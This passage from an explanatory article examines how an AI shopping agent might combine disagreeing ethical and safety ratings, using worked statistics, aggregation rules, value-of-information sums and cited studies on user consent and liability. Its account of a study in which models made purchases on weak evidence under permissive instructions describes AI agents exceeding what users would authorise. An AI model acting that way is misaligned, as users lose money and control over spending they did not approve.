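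equivalent independent raters = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation between errors)

In the example, each rater's error variance is 0.66, of which 0.20 is shared, so the errors have a correlation of 0.30. The three raters are worth 1.9 independent ones, and no number of such raters would be worth more than 3.3. The paper's main panel of ten AI judges had an error correlation of 0.21 and was worth about 3.5. Three frontier models from different companies had a correlation of 0.56, so they were worth only 1.4.

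As with the noise correction for ESG ratings, an agent can't use the scores alone to detect an error that all raters share, so it has to choose *s* from what it knows about the raters' sources. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* developed a general version of this model in 1981 and found the result quite sensitive to dependence, so the choice matters. Setting *s* to 0 because nobody has measured it assumes the most favourable case.

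An error shared by all raters matters less if it affects the makers being compared equally. If every rater overrates the furniture industry, two furniture makers both benefit, and the comparison between them is still valid.

### Makers that are hard to rate

The raters nearly agree about B and differ widely about A, yet the model gives both estimates the same standard deviation. The model assumes that the noise has the same known variance for every maker, so only the sum of the scores enters the formula. If that assumption holds, a wide spread is due to chance and is no evidence about how accurate the average is.

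Under that assumption, about a quarter of makers would have scores at least as spread out as A's, but only about 2 in 100 would have scores as close together as B's. B's scores may be unusually close because the company is easy to rate or because its raters copied from each other.

If some makers are harder to rate than others, the spread of a maker's scores is evidence of how noisy they are. Suppose the usual noise variance is 0.46, but A's is twice that (0.92) and B's is half (0.23). The agent should then pull A's estimate further towards the average maker and B's less far. A's estimate becomes 0.52 and B's 0.60, and the chance that A is better falls to 46 per cent, so the agent should now choose B.

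Some evidence supports this version. *Stock price reactions to ESG news* (Serafeim and Yoon, 2022) found that a company's average ESG rating predicted whether later news about its conduct would be good or bad, but less well when the raters disagreed. According to Kellogg Insight (2021), the data covered 31,854 observations of company news between January 2010 and June 2018. Serafeim and Yoon acknowledge that news is only a partial test.

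But an agent can't estimate the noise reliably from three scores. A's scores have a variance of 0.63 around their average, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true noise variance runs from 0.17 to about 25. As a compromise, the agent can average each maker's own variance with the usual one. If the maker's own variance gets a third of the weight, the noise variance is 0.52 for A and 0.31 for B, and the chance that A is better is 53 per cent. The weight of a third is a guess, but an agent with scores for thousands of companies could estimate how much the noise varies between them and set the weight accordingly.

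### Averages, medians and worst scores

Many agents will use a simpler rule than this model. The table shows the two makers' results under six rules. The last column shows B's result if its maker bribes Rater 3 to raise B's score from +0.4 to +3.0.

| Rule | Maker A | Maker B | B with one bought score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.37 |
| Median (middle score) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
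| Worst score | −0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Average of the two worst scores | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Raters 1 and 2 counted as one | 0.38 | 0.48 | 1.78 |
| Weighted by reliability, Rater 3 best | 0.09 | 0.46 | 2.39 |

With honest scores, the first two rules favour A and the other four favour B. Each row uses the same raters' scores, so the difference comes only from the rule.

The simple average suits raters that are about equally good and have separate sources, but one bought score can move it as far as the scale allows. The median hardly moves in the example, because the two honest scores for B are close together and the median must stay between them. It protects A less well. If A's maker had bribed Rater 2, the median could fall anywhere between the honest scores of −0.3 and +1.2. Two bribed raters out of three would control the median.

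The median also leaves out information about how far the highest and lowest scores are from the middle one. With three honest raters and bell-shaped errors, its error variance is about 35 per cent higher than the average's, so the median of three raters is only as accurate as the average of 2.2. If only Rater 3 visited A's factory, its −0.3 is the most valuable score in the table, but taking the median discounts it as an outlier.

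A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest, so with three raters it is the median. A winsorised mean replaces the extremes with the nearest remaining scores before averaging. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports no consensus on whether the mean or the median forecasts better. One study it cites found trimmed and winsorised means appealing when individual forecasts vary widely. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to trim, proving that a truncated mean is the best rule when some experts are dishonest and the aim is a small absolute error. It also proves that in more general settings even the best rule remains vulnerable, so an agent that trims should still find out which raters were paid.

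Cesarone and colleagues compute an investment portfolio's score from each rater and add up the *k* worst scores, where the investor chooses *k*. A maker would have to corrupt nearly every rater to beat this rule, but a single careless or hostile rater can give a good maker a bad result. The rule is a way to be cautious, not an estimate of quality. Cesarone and colleagues report better returns and lower risk than with other methods, but this doesn't show that the chosen companies behaved better.

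The fifth rule averages the scores from Raters 1 and 2 before combining the result with Rater 3's score. This is right if Raters 1 and 2 both score the same company report, because a simple average of all three scores would count that report twice. Wang and colleagues describe a related method that groups forecasts by past performance and averages within each group first.

### Equal weights or estimated weights?

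The last row of the table assumes that the scores of Rater 3 have a correlation of 0.9 with true quality and those of the other two 0.6. If *r* is a rater's correlation with the truth, and the errors are independent, the rater's standard score should get a weight in proportion to:

r ÷ (1 − r²)

This is 4.7 for Rater 3 and 0.94 for the others, so Rater 3 counts five times as much as either of them. The chance that A is better falls to 25 per cent. Good weights can therefore matter more than extra raters, but the rule does worst when Rater 3 takes the bribe.

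When errors are correlated, the ideal weights depend on the correlations too. Wang and colleagues give the classic formula, which for two unbiased raters X and Y comes to:

X's weight = (Y's error variance − covariance) ÷ (X's error variance + Y's error variance − 2 × covariance)

Suppose X's error variance is 0.5 and Y's is 1. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the weights are 0.88 for X and 0.12 for Y. If the correlation is 0.8, the weights are 1.18 and −0.18, so a higher score from Y would lower the estimate for the maker. An agent with a few dozen past cases can't reliably tell a correlation of 0.6 from one of 0.8.

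This instability helps explain why simple averages often do as well as weights that should in theory be better, which forecasters call the forecast combination puzzle. In the M4 forecasting competition, which had 100,000 data series, an equal-weight combination came third for yearly series. Wang and colleagues cite another study in which few weighting schemes beat the simple average when forecasting economic growth and unemployment.

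The possible gain over equal weights is often small. If the errors of X and Y are independent, the best weights are two thirds for X and one third for Y, which give an error variance of 0.33, compared with 0.375 for equal weights. An agent that mistakenly swapped the two weights would get 0.50, so relative to equal weights it would lose three times as much as it could gain by getting them right.

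*When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that equal weights are best exactly when each rater's error variance plus its covariances with all the other raters comes to the same total. Raters with equal variances and equal correlations meet this condition, but so can others. In forecasts of the US stock market's return over safe government bills, the condition nearly held one month ahead, and weights close to equal did best. At 12 and 24 months, estimated weights did best.

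Their method blends the two:

weight = λ × equal weight + (1 − λ) × estimated weight

If the estimated weights for three raters are 0.7, 0.4 and −0.1, and λ is 0.8, the blended weights are 0.41, 0.35 and 0.25. Because of the blending, a strange estimate does little harm. At one month, the blend predicted better than the historical average, even in cases where equal weights and estimated weights each predicted worse than that average.

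*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that standard tests usually can't distinguish the performance of estimated weights from that of equal weights, because uncertainty in the forecasts themselves can hide even large differences. Many reported ties may therefore be real differences that the tests failed to detect, so the puzzle doesn't prove that weights are unimportant.

Equal weights also fail when one source is much better than the rest. Averaging two independent raters is less accurate than using the better one alone when the other's error variance is more than three times as large. Kohli found that the best of nine AI judges beat the panel's majority vote, because the others' weaker and largely redundant votes diluted its own. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, a panel of 11 mixed models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, and the three frontier models to 1.4.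 The frontier models' majority vote was still more accurate on one of the two tests, at 93.3 per cent against 91.5, so a more independent panel can do worse if its judges are weaker.

In simulations by Berg and colleagues, principal component analysis, a common statistical way to merge scores, never did better than a simple average. The method automatically sets the weights to produce the combined score that varies most. Because noise adds variation, it gave noisier ratings more weight.

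An agent that rates the treatment of workers seldom has the past errors that a forecaster would use to estimate weights. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) considers equal performance a plausible default under such uncertainty. That default seems right for raters that have passed basic checks on their methods, sources and funding. It doesn't extend to a certificate from a lenient inspector whom the maker chose and paid, because the research on forecasts mostly compared honest attempts at the same task.

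### Combining probabilities

Some sources give a probability instead of a score. An agent can combine probabilities with a linear pool, which averages them, or a logarithmic pool, which averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back to a probability.

The linear and logarithmic pools differ most when one source is extreme. Suppose two inspectors put the chance that a factory treats its workers well at 70 per cent, and a third puts it at 0.1 per cent. The linear pool gives 47 per cent and the logarithmic pool gives 15. If the third inspector had said 99.9 per cent, the results would be 80 and 95. The logarithmic pool suits sources that reserve extreme probabilities for strong evidence, but it gives a dishonest source far more power, because a single score of 0 makes the combined score 0 whatever the other sources say.

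Neither pool adds up separate evidence. If two inspectors both say 80 per cent, both pools return 80 per cent. That is right if one inspector copied the other. If they found independent evidence, the agent should combine it by multiplying:

combined odds = prior odds × (first odds ÷ prior odds) × (second odds ÷ prior odds)

The prior odds are the odds that the factory is good before either inspection. If half of all factories are good, the prior odds are 1 to 1, and each inspector's 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1. The combined odds are then 4 times 4, or 16 to 1, which is a probability of 94 per cent. But if 80 per cent of all factories are good, the inspectors have learned nothing that favours this one, and the combined probability stays at 80 per cent.

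When sources are neither fully copied nor fully independent, an agent can average their probabilities and then move the average away from the prior, a step statisticians call extremising. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) shows that when each further source adds less than the one before, averaging is substantially better than trusting a random expert, and extremising improves the guarantee further. To extremise, the agent has to know the prior. Wang and colleagues cite a study showing that extremising isn't always appropriate. With copied opinions, it would make the agent overconfident.

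Sources may also give a full range of possible values with a probability for each. The linear pool of such ranges has this variance:

pooled variance = average variance + variance of the sources' estimates

Unlike the model of noisy raters, the linear pool is less certain when ratings are further apart. In the example, each rater alone gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.68. The pool's standard deviation is 0.83 for A and 0.68 for B, while the model's is 0.47 for both. If the raters' errors are independent, the pool is too cautious, because adding raters never makes it more certain than a typical single rater. Wang and colleagues note that it can be underconfident even when every source is calibrated. When the sources are overconfident, the pool's wider distribution can correct for this.

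### Missing ratings, expired certificates and pass marks

When a rating is missing for reasons unrelated to quality, the agent should leave it out and reduce *n*. It shouldn't enter a zero, which would count as a mediocre rating that no rater gave. But if the agent leaves out missing ratings, a maker can benefit from hiding a bad one. Without Rater 3's −0.3, A's estimate rises from 0.64 to 1.00, and the chance that A is better than B rises from 56 to 74 per cent.

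Ratings are often missing for a reason. Berg and colleagues point out that companies which report their emissions may not be representative of all companies. Suppose makers can suppress any score from Rater 3 that is below average. If that score is missing, the agent can infer that it was below 0, but not how far below. Given A's two good scores, the expected value of the hidden one is −0.42. With that value, the formula gives an estimate of 0.59, close to the 0.64 the agent would have reached with the real score.

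An agent can use the same calculation for a certificate by treating it as a hidden score above a pass mark. Suppose A has a pass from a third rater as well as its two good scores. If only 30 per cent of makers pass, the estimate rises from 1.00 to 1.18. If 90 per cent pass, it rises only to 1.01, because a maker with two good scores was already nearly certain to pass. Failing the easy test would be much stronger evidence than passing it. An agent that gave every certificate a fixed bonus, such as +1, would overvalue the easy ones most.

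An expired certificate is weaker evidence of a maker's current quality, because the maker may have changed since earning it. Suppose half of all makers were good when certificates were issued, and 80 per cent of the good makers and 20 per cent of the bad ones earned one, so that a certificate had a likelihood ratio of 4. If a quarter of the good makers have since become bad and a quarter of the bad ones have become good, then 65 per cent of the makers that are good now once earned the certificate, as did 35 per cent of those that are bad now. The likelihood ratio has fallen to about 1.9.

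Failure to renew may also be evidence. If 20 per cent of certified makers that are good now let the certificate lapse, compared with 60 per cent of those that are bad now, the lapse has a likelihood ratio of one third. Multiplying this by 1.9 gives about 0.6, so the expired certificate counts slightly against the maker. An agent should therefore find out whether the certifier withdrew the certificate, the maker dropped it, or the renewal is late.

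Old ratings lose weight in a similar way. If a maker's quality when it was rated correlates at 0.8 with its quality now, the old score's correlation with present quality falls from 0.73 to 0.59. By the weighting formula above, the old score should then count for a little over half as much as a current score from the same rater.

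## When should the agent choose, check further or ask the user?

Two scores can disagree and both be right if one covers pollution and the other covers the treatment of workers. An agent that averages them is deciding how much each issue matters, which is for the user to decide. The agent has to recognise such cases and work out whether to choose anyway, look for more evidence, ask the user or buy nothing.

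### One harm set against another

In *The Signal in the Noise*, Berg and colleagues argue that combining different issues into one score always expresses someone's preferences. This would hold even if raters measured everything perfectly.

For example, suppose that every rater agrees on these scores for makers A and B:

| | Environment | Labour |
|---|---|---|
| Maker A | +1.5 | −0.3 |
| Maker B | +0.4 | +0.6 |

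If the environment carries a share *w* of the weight and labour carries the rest, the totals are:

A's total = 1.5w − 0.3(1 − w)

B's total = 0.4w + 0.6(1 − w)

A's total is higher when *w* is above 0.45. A user who gives both issues equal weight should therefore buy from A (0.6 against 0.5), while a user who gives the environment 40 per cent should buy from B (0.52 against 0.42). More accurate raters would not resolve the disagreement between these users, because it is about values.

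A weighted average also lets a company offset harm in one area with good conduct in another. In an example from Berg and colleagues, a company scores 60 for its treatment of women and 20 for its treatment of LGBTQ+ employees, an average of 40. If the scores changed to 50 and 30, the average would still be 40, but most people would object to treating women worse in exchange for treating LGBTQ+ employees better. Yet ESG raters' formulas are close to weighted averages, so one could calculate how much more CO₂ a company could emit after adding a woman to its board without changing its overall score.

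Counting only the worst score would reward the trade, because the lowest score rises from 20 to 30. A minimum score for each group works better. With a minimum of 55, the company fails both before and after the trade, and passes only once both groups' scores reach 55. But an agent shouldn't impose minimums that nobody asked for, because some users accept trade-offs. Berg and colleagues mention people who might tolerate a slightly worse human rights record in return for a massive cut in emissions.

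An agent that buys for several people may find that they have no common ranking. Berg and colleagues cite a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the 18th century. One person ranks apples above bananas above coconuts, a second ranks bananas above coconuts above apples, and a third ranks coconuts above apples above bananas. Two of the three prefer apples to bananas, two prefer bananas to coconuts, and two prefer coconuts to apples. If an agent compared two fruits, kept the winner and compared it with the third, the order of the comparisons would decide what it bought. A household or company therefore needs to tell the agent whose priorities count.

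### A language model's default weights

If the user states no priorities, the weights come from the model. Li and Yu (2025), in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, asked 12 models questions from an existing survey of fund managers. Newer models have since replaced these. Each model answered 100 times in the role of a fund manager. In one question, the models rated how material eight environmental and social matters were to a company's long-term value, from 0 (immaterial) to 4 (highly material).

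The table shows four of the eight matters. The last column gives the weight an agent would put on emissions if it split its weight between emissions and employees in proportion to these answers.

| | Emissions | Ecology | Employees | Suppliers | Average of all eight | Weight on emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund managers | 2.50 | 2.23 | 2.59 | 2.31 | 2.29 | 49% |
| Average of 12 models | 3.41 | 3.16 | 3.22 | 2.36 | 2.84 | 51% |
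| GPT-5 | 2.78 | 2.03 | 2.94 | 1.95 | 2.29 | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.38 | 40% |

On average, the models rated environmental issues as much more material than the fund managers did, but the two groups nearly agreed about suppliers. GPT-5's overall average was the same as the managers', but it gave more weight to emissions and less to suppliers.

With these weights, an agent running on GPT-5 would buy from A and one running on Claude Sonnet 4 would buy from B. If the labour score covered suppliers' workers instead of employees, Claude Sonnet 4's weight on emissions would be 50 per cent and the agent running on it would switch to A. The conversion is rough, because the survey asked about financial relevance and a shopper may care about right and wrong. But it shows that a default nobody chose could easily decide a purchase.

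The models' answers also varied much less than people's. All 12 models answered that they were very or extremely concerned about climate change, compared with 49 per cent of American retail investors in another survey. A third of the fund managers would not accept any loss of return for better environmental and social performance, but none of the models gave that answer. An agent with similar defaults might pay extra for a greener product when its user would not. When Li and Yu removed the instruction to answer as a fund manager, the ChatGPT models' answers favoured ESG even more.

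### From four makers to one question

An agent can often narrow the choice before it asks about priorities. Suppose two more makers, C and D, sell the same product at the same price as A and B:

| | Environment | Labour |
|---|---|---|
| Maker A | +1.5 | −0.3 |
| Maker B | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Maker C | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| Maker D | +0.9 | +0.1 |

The agent can drop C because B scores better on both issues, so no set of weights would favour C. C might still be the better maker, because the scores are noisy, but the agent has no evidence for preferring it. If C were cheaper than B, the agent would have to keep it as an option.

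Next, the agent applies the user's fixed requirements. If the user refuses to buy from makers that treat workers worse than average, the agent rules out A, however clean its factories are. It has to do this before any weighting, because an agent that looked only at the highest total would never consider D. Whatever the weights, either A or B has a higher total than D. Once A is ruled out, D has a higher total than B for any user who gives the environment more than half the weight.

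The agent should look at the data behind the −0.3 before it rejects A for good. In practice, that score would be uncertain, since the social scores of the six ESG raters had an average correlation of 0.42. If A's −0.3 came from one such rater, there would be about a 40 per cent chance, under the model of noisy raters, that A treats its workers better than average. The score might reflect a strike over unpaid wages, or only a questionnaire that the company left unanswered. A user who objects to forced overtime would care far more about the strike than the questionnaire.

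If the data confirm the score, B and D remain. The agent then needs to know only whether the user cares more about the environment or about workers, not exactly how much more. Under the formal test in *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a question has no value as information if the answer cannot change the agent's beliefs, its authority to act or the value of any option. If B had beaten D on both issues, asking about priorities would have wasted the user's time.

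If no maker meets the user's requirement, the agent should decline to buy rather than relax the requirement on its own. It should also decline if the only evidence that a product meets a requirement is a certificate it can't trace to an issuer. An office may run out of paper if the agent declines, so for routine goods the user could name an acceptable fallback in advance.

### What a check is worth

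*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the theory of when to seek more information to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to AI agents that can either ask the user a question or act. The same formula covers any other check:

value of a check = expected value of the best choice after the check − expected value of the best choice now

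The check is worthwhile if this value exceeds its cost, including the user's time.

In the example with three noisy raters, A had a 56 per cent chance of being the more responsible maker. Suppose the right choice is worth £20 more to the user than the wrong one, perhaps because the user would pay that much extra for better conduct. If a check raises the chance of choosing correctly to 80 per cent, it is worth:

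(0.80 − 0.56) × £20 = £4.80

A check that is right 80 per cent of the time would do this. If it favours A, the chance that A is better rises to 84 per cent, and the agent buys from A as it would have anyway. If it favours B, B has a 76 per cent chance of being better, and the agent switches. All of the £4.80 comes from the cases in which the agent switches. A check that is right only 55 per cent of the time is worth nothing here. Even when it favours B, A has a 51 per cent chance of being better, so the agent would buy from A whatever the result.

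The value also depends on what a mistake costs:

| Purchase | Cost of the wrong choice | Value of the same check |
|---|---|---|
| A box of pens | £1 | £0.24 |
| The original example | £20 | £4.80 |
| The same, if the user notices the mistake and can return the product for £5 | £5 | £1.20 |
| A supply contract for a year | £2,000 | £480 |

Being able to return a product makes checking before purchase less valuable only if someone discovers the mistake in time. That rarely happens with credence attributes, which buyers can't easily verify even after using the product, so the agent should treat most purchases that depend on them as final. If the user can't wait, the agent can buy now and finish checking before the return period ends.

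An agent with many users can share the cost of a check among them. A £6,000 laboratory test would not be worth buying for one £20 decision, but it would pay for itself over 1,250 such decisions, as long as the result still applied to the product on sale.

The calculation also suggests how much an agent should pay for a rating. In the blender prototype from Consumer Reports, the agent first learns that ratings exist for every blender the user is considering, then buys a licence to use them. Before buying, it knows what the ratings cover but not the ratings themselves, which is the situation the formula describes. If the ratings are worth £4.80 to the user, a licence for 50p is well worth buying. A licence from a second rater is worth much less if both raters rely on the same laboratory. How agents should find and query such ratings remains an open question. Incentives could also be a problem,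 because if the agent's provider pays for licences and the user bears the losses from bad choices, the provider has a reason to buy too few.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on shopping, choosing flights, guessing animals and diagnosing diseases, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now superseded. In the shopping task, they removed details from requests, so that "a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" might become "a t-shirt". The agent estimated how likely each possible preference was, imagined the answers to several questions, and asked the most valuable question if its value outweighed the burden of asking it. The method did at least as well as the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each task.

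The method did less well when the penalty for asking a question was high. In one series of tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it beat the best alternative at the three lowest penalties and lost at the two highest. At the highest penalty, it scored −0.96 while an agent that asked nothing scored 0, so it was asking too many questions. The method also relies on the model's own probabilities, which were less well calibrated for diseases than for animals. An agent that is overconfident about a maker will undervalue checks on that maker.

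### Safety certificates

This kind of sum doesn't work well for safety. Suppose an agent finds an electric heater that costs £15 less than the others, but can't confirm its safety certificate. If one in 1,000 such heaters causes a fire that costs £200,000, the expected loss is £200, far more than the saving. If one in 100,000 does, the expected loss is £2 and the heater looks worth buying. An agent can't tell from a product page which probability is closer to the truth. The fire could also hurt neighbours or children, who had no say in the purchase.

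An agent should not accept a good environmental score or a discount in place of a required safety certificate. If it can't confirm the certificate in the issuer's own records, it should not buy the product.

When a safety certificate conflicts with a failed test, the agent should normally not buy the product until someone explains the difference. For Lean Screen, this would have meant avoiding the sunscreen after CHOICE's first result of SPF 4. The user would have lost little, because four other sunscreens had passed. Under this rule, a good maker will sometimes lose a sale because of a laboratory's mistake, and a rival could exploit the rule by publishing a false failure. The agent should at least require a named laboratory and a report it can read, and reconsider when new tests appear.

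### How far an agent may go alone

A user may not want an agent to pay without asking, even when it has found a suitable product. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) drew on real reviews to write 270 cases about buying clothes or booking hotels. Fifteen people played the shopper and decided whether the agent should buy automatically, confirm first or not buy.

In the most favourable clothing and hotel cases, the product suited the shopper, the evidence addressed the shopper's main concern, the price was normal, returns were allowed and there was no rush. Even then, an automatic purchase was allowed in only 26 of 63 answers, confirmation was requested in 33 and the purchase was rejected in four. This fits a survey of 25,590 people, cited in the paper, in which 74 per cent would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete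 a purchase alone.

The researchers then changed one factor at a time and gave the same cases to 16 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the price was 20 per cent over the stated budget, the models bought in only 0.4 per cent of cases. They held back less reliably when the evidence was weak, either because the product page lacked the information that mattered to the shopper or because the reviews disagreed about it. When told to be cautious, every model nearly always held back in these cases. Under the most permissive instruction, the models bought in about 40 per cent of them, though the Gemini models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 still nearly always held back. In 60 per cent of the purchases made on weak evidence, the model had reported that the evidence was missing or conflicting.

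A separate check worked better than the buying model's own judgement. A second, cheaper model read only the product information and the shopper's main concern, and sent the purchase back for confirmation if the evidence was insufficient. This stopped every purchase based on weak evidence. Under the most permissive instruction, it asked for confirmation 181 times, compared with 657 times under a rule of always asking. But the test cases made missing evidence fairly obvious, and a lenient certifier would be harder to spot in a real shop.

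The 15 people often disagreed about where the agent should stop, so no single rule would suit everyone. With 30 to 40 of a person's own decisions, a simple statistical model predicted that person's other decisions about automatic purchases with a median accuracy of 79 per cent. For the one person who judged all 270 cases, a model trained on clothing decisions predicted hotel decisions, or the reverse, with only 31 or 32 per cent accuracy, roughly the same as guessing among three answers. An agent that has learned when a user wants to confirm a pair of shoes therefore shouldn't assume it knows when they want to confirm an investment fund. The participants risked no money of their own, and two of them were among the paper's authors.

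Visa and OpenAI plan to let users set spending caps, restrict which merchants an agent can use, and require approval for some purchases, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). A spending cap limits the damage from a mistake but doesn't detect a bad certificate. A £30 cap would block an expensive, well-tested heater but allow a cheap, untested one. Users who care about evidence need limits based on it, such as "confirm first if one rater puts the maker below average on labour".

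### The case against frequent questions

Asking the user every time might seem the safest policy. ChatGPT Wallet, which lets OpenAI's agents pay for things, works this way. OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). Users review the items and the total, then approve with a fingerprint or face scan (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026).

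Wagman (2026) argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that this safeguard will not and should not last, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only a faster checkout button. Questions also take time and may require the user to reveal private information. In the tests by Dong and colleagues, agents that always asked a fixed number of questions improved with a few questions but got worse as the number grew. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites earlier research showing that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do their tasks.

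Too many questions can also make each answer less useful. Suppose an agent asks about all 200 of a user's purchases in a year, but the answers matter for only ten. If the user gets tired and reads only a quarter of the questions carefully, that will include about two or three of the important ones. If the agent had asked only those ten, the user might have read them all.

Rules written in advance don't cover every case. Shimizu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ting Yan in which rules written by users protected them less well than approving each action. That is a good reason to keep approvals while agents are new, and for large or irreversible purchases. But approving a payment doesn't settle a conflict between raters. A user who sees a frying pan and a total of £40 may approve the purchase without knowing that two laboratories disagree about the coating.

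It is better for the agent to ask fewer, more important questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that asks only when the value of asking, minus the burden of the exchange, exceeds the value of acting immediately. Long messages from either side add to that burden. In the example of A and B, suppose the agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the user gives the environment more than 45 per cent of the weight. If the right choice is again worth £20 more than the wrong one, a clear answer is worth 0.40 × £20, or £8. If earlier purchases have already made the agent 95 per cent sure, the answer is worth only £1 and may not justify an interruption. The agent can also reuse the answer for similar purchases, which makes the first question worth more than its value for a single purchase.

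### Who answers for a bad purchase

The rules are clearest for businesses that use agents to deal with their customers. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority's guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), makes a business as responsible for its AI agent as for an employee, even if another company built the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover and ordered to compensate customers. A service that uses an agent to compare deals must give accurate results that match the customer's criteria. It must also disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers.

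The legal position is less clear for a general assistant. In *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, written for Which?, Downes says it is uncertain who is responsible if ChatGPT or Gemini points a shopper to a fraudulent retailer or misrepresents a product. It is also unclear whether two British payment protections would apply to purchases made on an AI's recommendation or inside an AI platform: Section 75, which covers credit card purchases between £100 and £30,000, and chargeback, which lets a bank reverse a card payment. Fully autonomous shopping agents are not yet readily available in the UK, largely because payment rules require "active consent" at the point of sale.

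ChatGPT Wallet, which is available only in the US, keeps existing card protections for eligible disputes, but these suit fraud or failed delivery better than an agent's bad judgement. Wagman gives the example of an agent with a $5,000 holiday budget that books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend. The user authorised the payments and the merchants delivered what the agent ordered, so it isn't clear who should bear the loss. The bank may be unable to help because it can see what the agent spent but not what the user authorised (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions*, 2026).

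A purchase based on a bad rating raises the same difficulty. A user who asks for a responsible maker may receive the product on time and in perfect condition even though the agent relied on a worthless seal. Wagman suggests assigning losses in advance, for example to whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. If the certificate had expired, that would probably be the agent's provider, whose software could have looked it up in seconds. If the certifier had passed a factory without visiting it, the certifier would be the better candidate, because the provider could hardly have known. Until such rules exist, an agent working out what a check is worth should assume that the user will bear the whole loss.

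## How do weak scores turn into confident choices?

An agent can make a badly supported purchase even if no rater lied and every calculation was correct. This can happen through laundering, which, unlike gaming, doesn't require anyone to cheat. Laundering means passing weak evidence through steps that hide its weakness, so that the result looks well supported.

In *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* (2016), the statistician Andrew Gelman complained that textbooks, including his own, present statistics as a way to turn randomness into certainty. He called this "uncertainty laundering". A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Researchers conventionally call a result "statistically significant" if its p-value is below 0.05. A researcher who gets 0.04 from noisy data can publish a discovery, while one who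 gets 0.20 will struggle to publish at all. Gelman didn't think another statistic would solve this, because people can misuse confidence intervals and other methods in the same way.

### From six scores to one order

Something similar can happen to the two makers from the earlier example. Three raters gave maker A scores of +1.2, +0.9 and −0.3, and gave maker B scores of +0.5, +0.6 and +0.4.

| Step | What the agent passes on | What it drops |
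|---|---|---|
| Average | A 0.6, B 0.5 | Rater 3 put A below average, while the raters nearly agreed about B |
| Ranking | A first, B second | The gap is only 0.1 |
| Description | "A is the more responsible maker" | The ranking compared ratings, not conduct, and A has only about a 56 per cent chance of being better |
| Purchase | An order from A | B was a close alternative |

Each step gives the same output for very different inputs. Three scores of 0.6 would also average 0.6, and A would still rank first if it averaged 3.0 and B averaged −3.0. The largest jump is from the ranking to the description, which turns a fact about six numbers into a claim about how two companies behave. An agent that later finds three past orders from A may then take them as evidence that A is a trusted supplier, although all three came from the same narrow lead.

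### Thresholds

If an agent shortlists only makers that score above +1, the next step gets no information about how far each maker was above or below that cutoff.

The makers on the shortlist will also look better than they are. *Statistical-significance filtering is a noise amplifier* (2019) explains that publishing only significant results biases estimates upward. A shortlist does the same to ratings, because errors in a maker's favor help it get on the list. In the model of noisy raters, with a correlation of 0.54 between raters and no shared errors, makers that one rater scores above +1 have an average score of 1.53 but an average true quality of only 1.12. Raising the threshold to +2 doesn't help, since the average score is then 2.37 and the average true quality is 1.74. *Abandon Statistical Significance* (McShane, Gal and colleagues, 2017) likewise argues that changing the p-value threshold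 doesn't solve the problem.

A language model can produce a similar effect without any stated threshold. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) compared two ways of predicting how shoppers respond to coupons. Probabilities read directly from the model were spread smoothly. When a model was trained to write two to four sentences of reasons before answering, 87 per cent of its probabilities fell below 0.02 or above 0.98. These probabilities contained almost no information that the direct ones lacked. An agent that writes a paragraph in favour of A could therefore move from 56 per cent to near certainty without learning anything.

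### Copies that count as confirmation

Three web pages that repeat one rating can look like three ratings. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested this in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* with two small models and two older Gemini models. The models judged claims about invented people, so they had to rely on the news reports in the prompt. They saw one report, three identical reports from different outlets, or the same three reports with a note explaining that they were reprints of one wire story. The table shows how many of 80 false claims each model accepted.

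| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The copies strongly influenced the two small models, but the increases for the Gemini models were not statistically significant. The note made no significant difference to the small models. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed it but overcorrected. Three copies provide as much evidence as one report, and one report had persuaded the model 64 per cent of the time, but with the note it accepted none of the false claims. It treated true claims about invented people in nearly the same way, so the note had made it more suspicious without improving its judgement.

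Telling an agent to count each source once can also undercount the evidence, because a source may supply several reports that are only partly dependent on each other. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how much such reports should count if each is right 65 per cent of the time. In the table, three reports from one source all support a claim that started with a 50 per cent probability. The last column is derived from the paper's figures.

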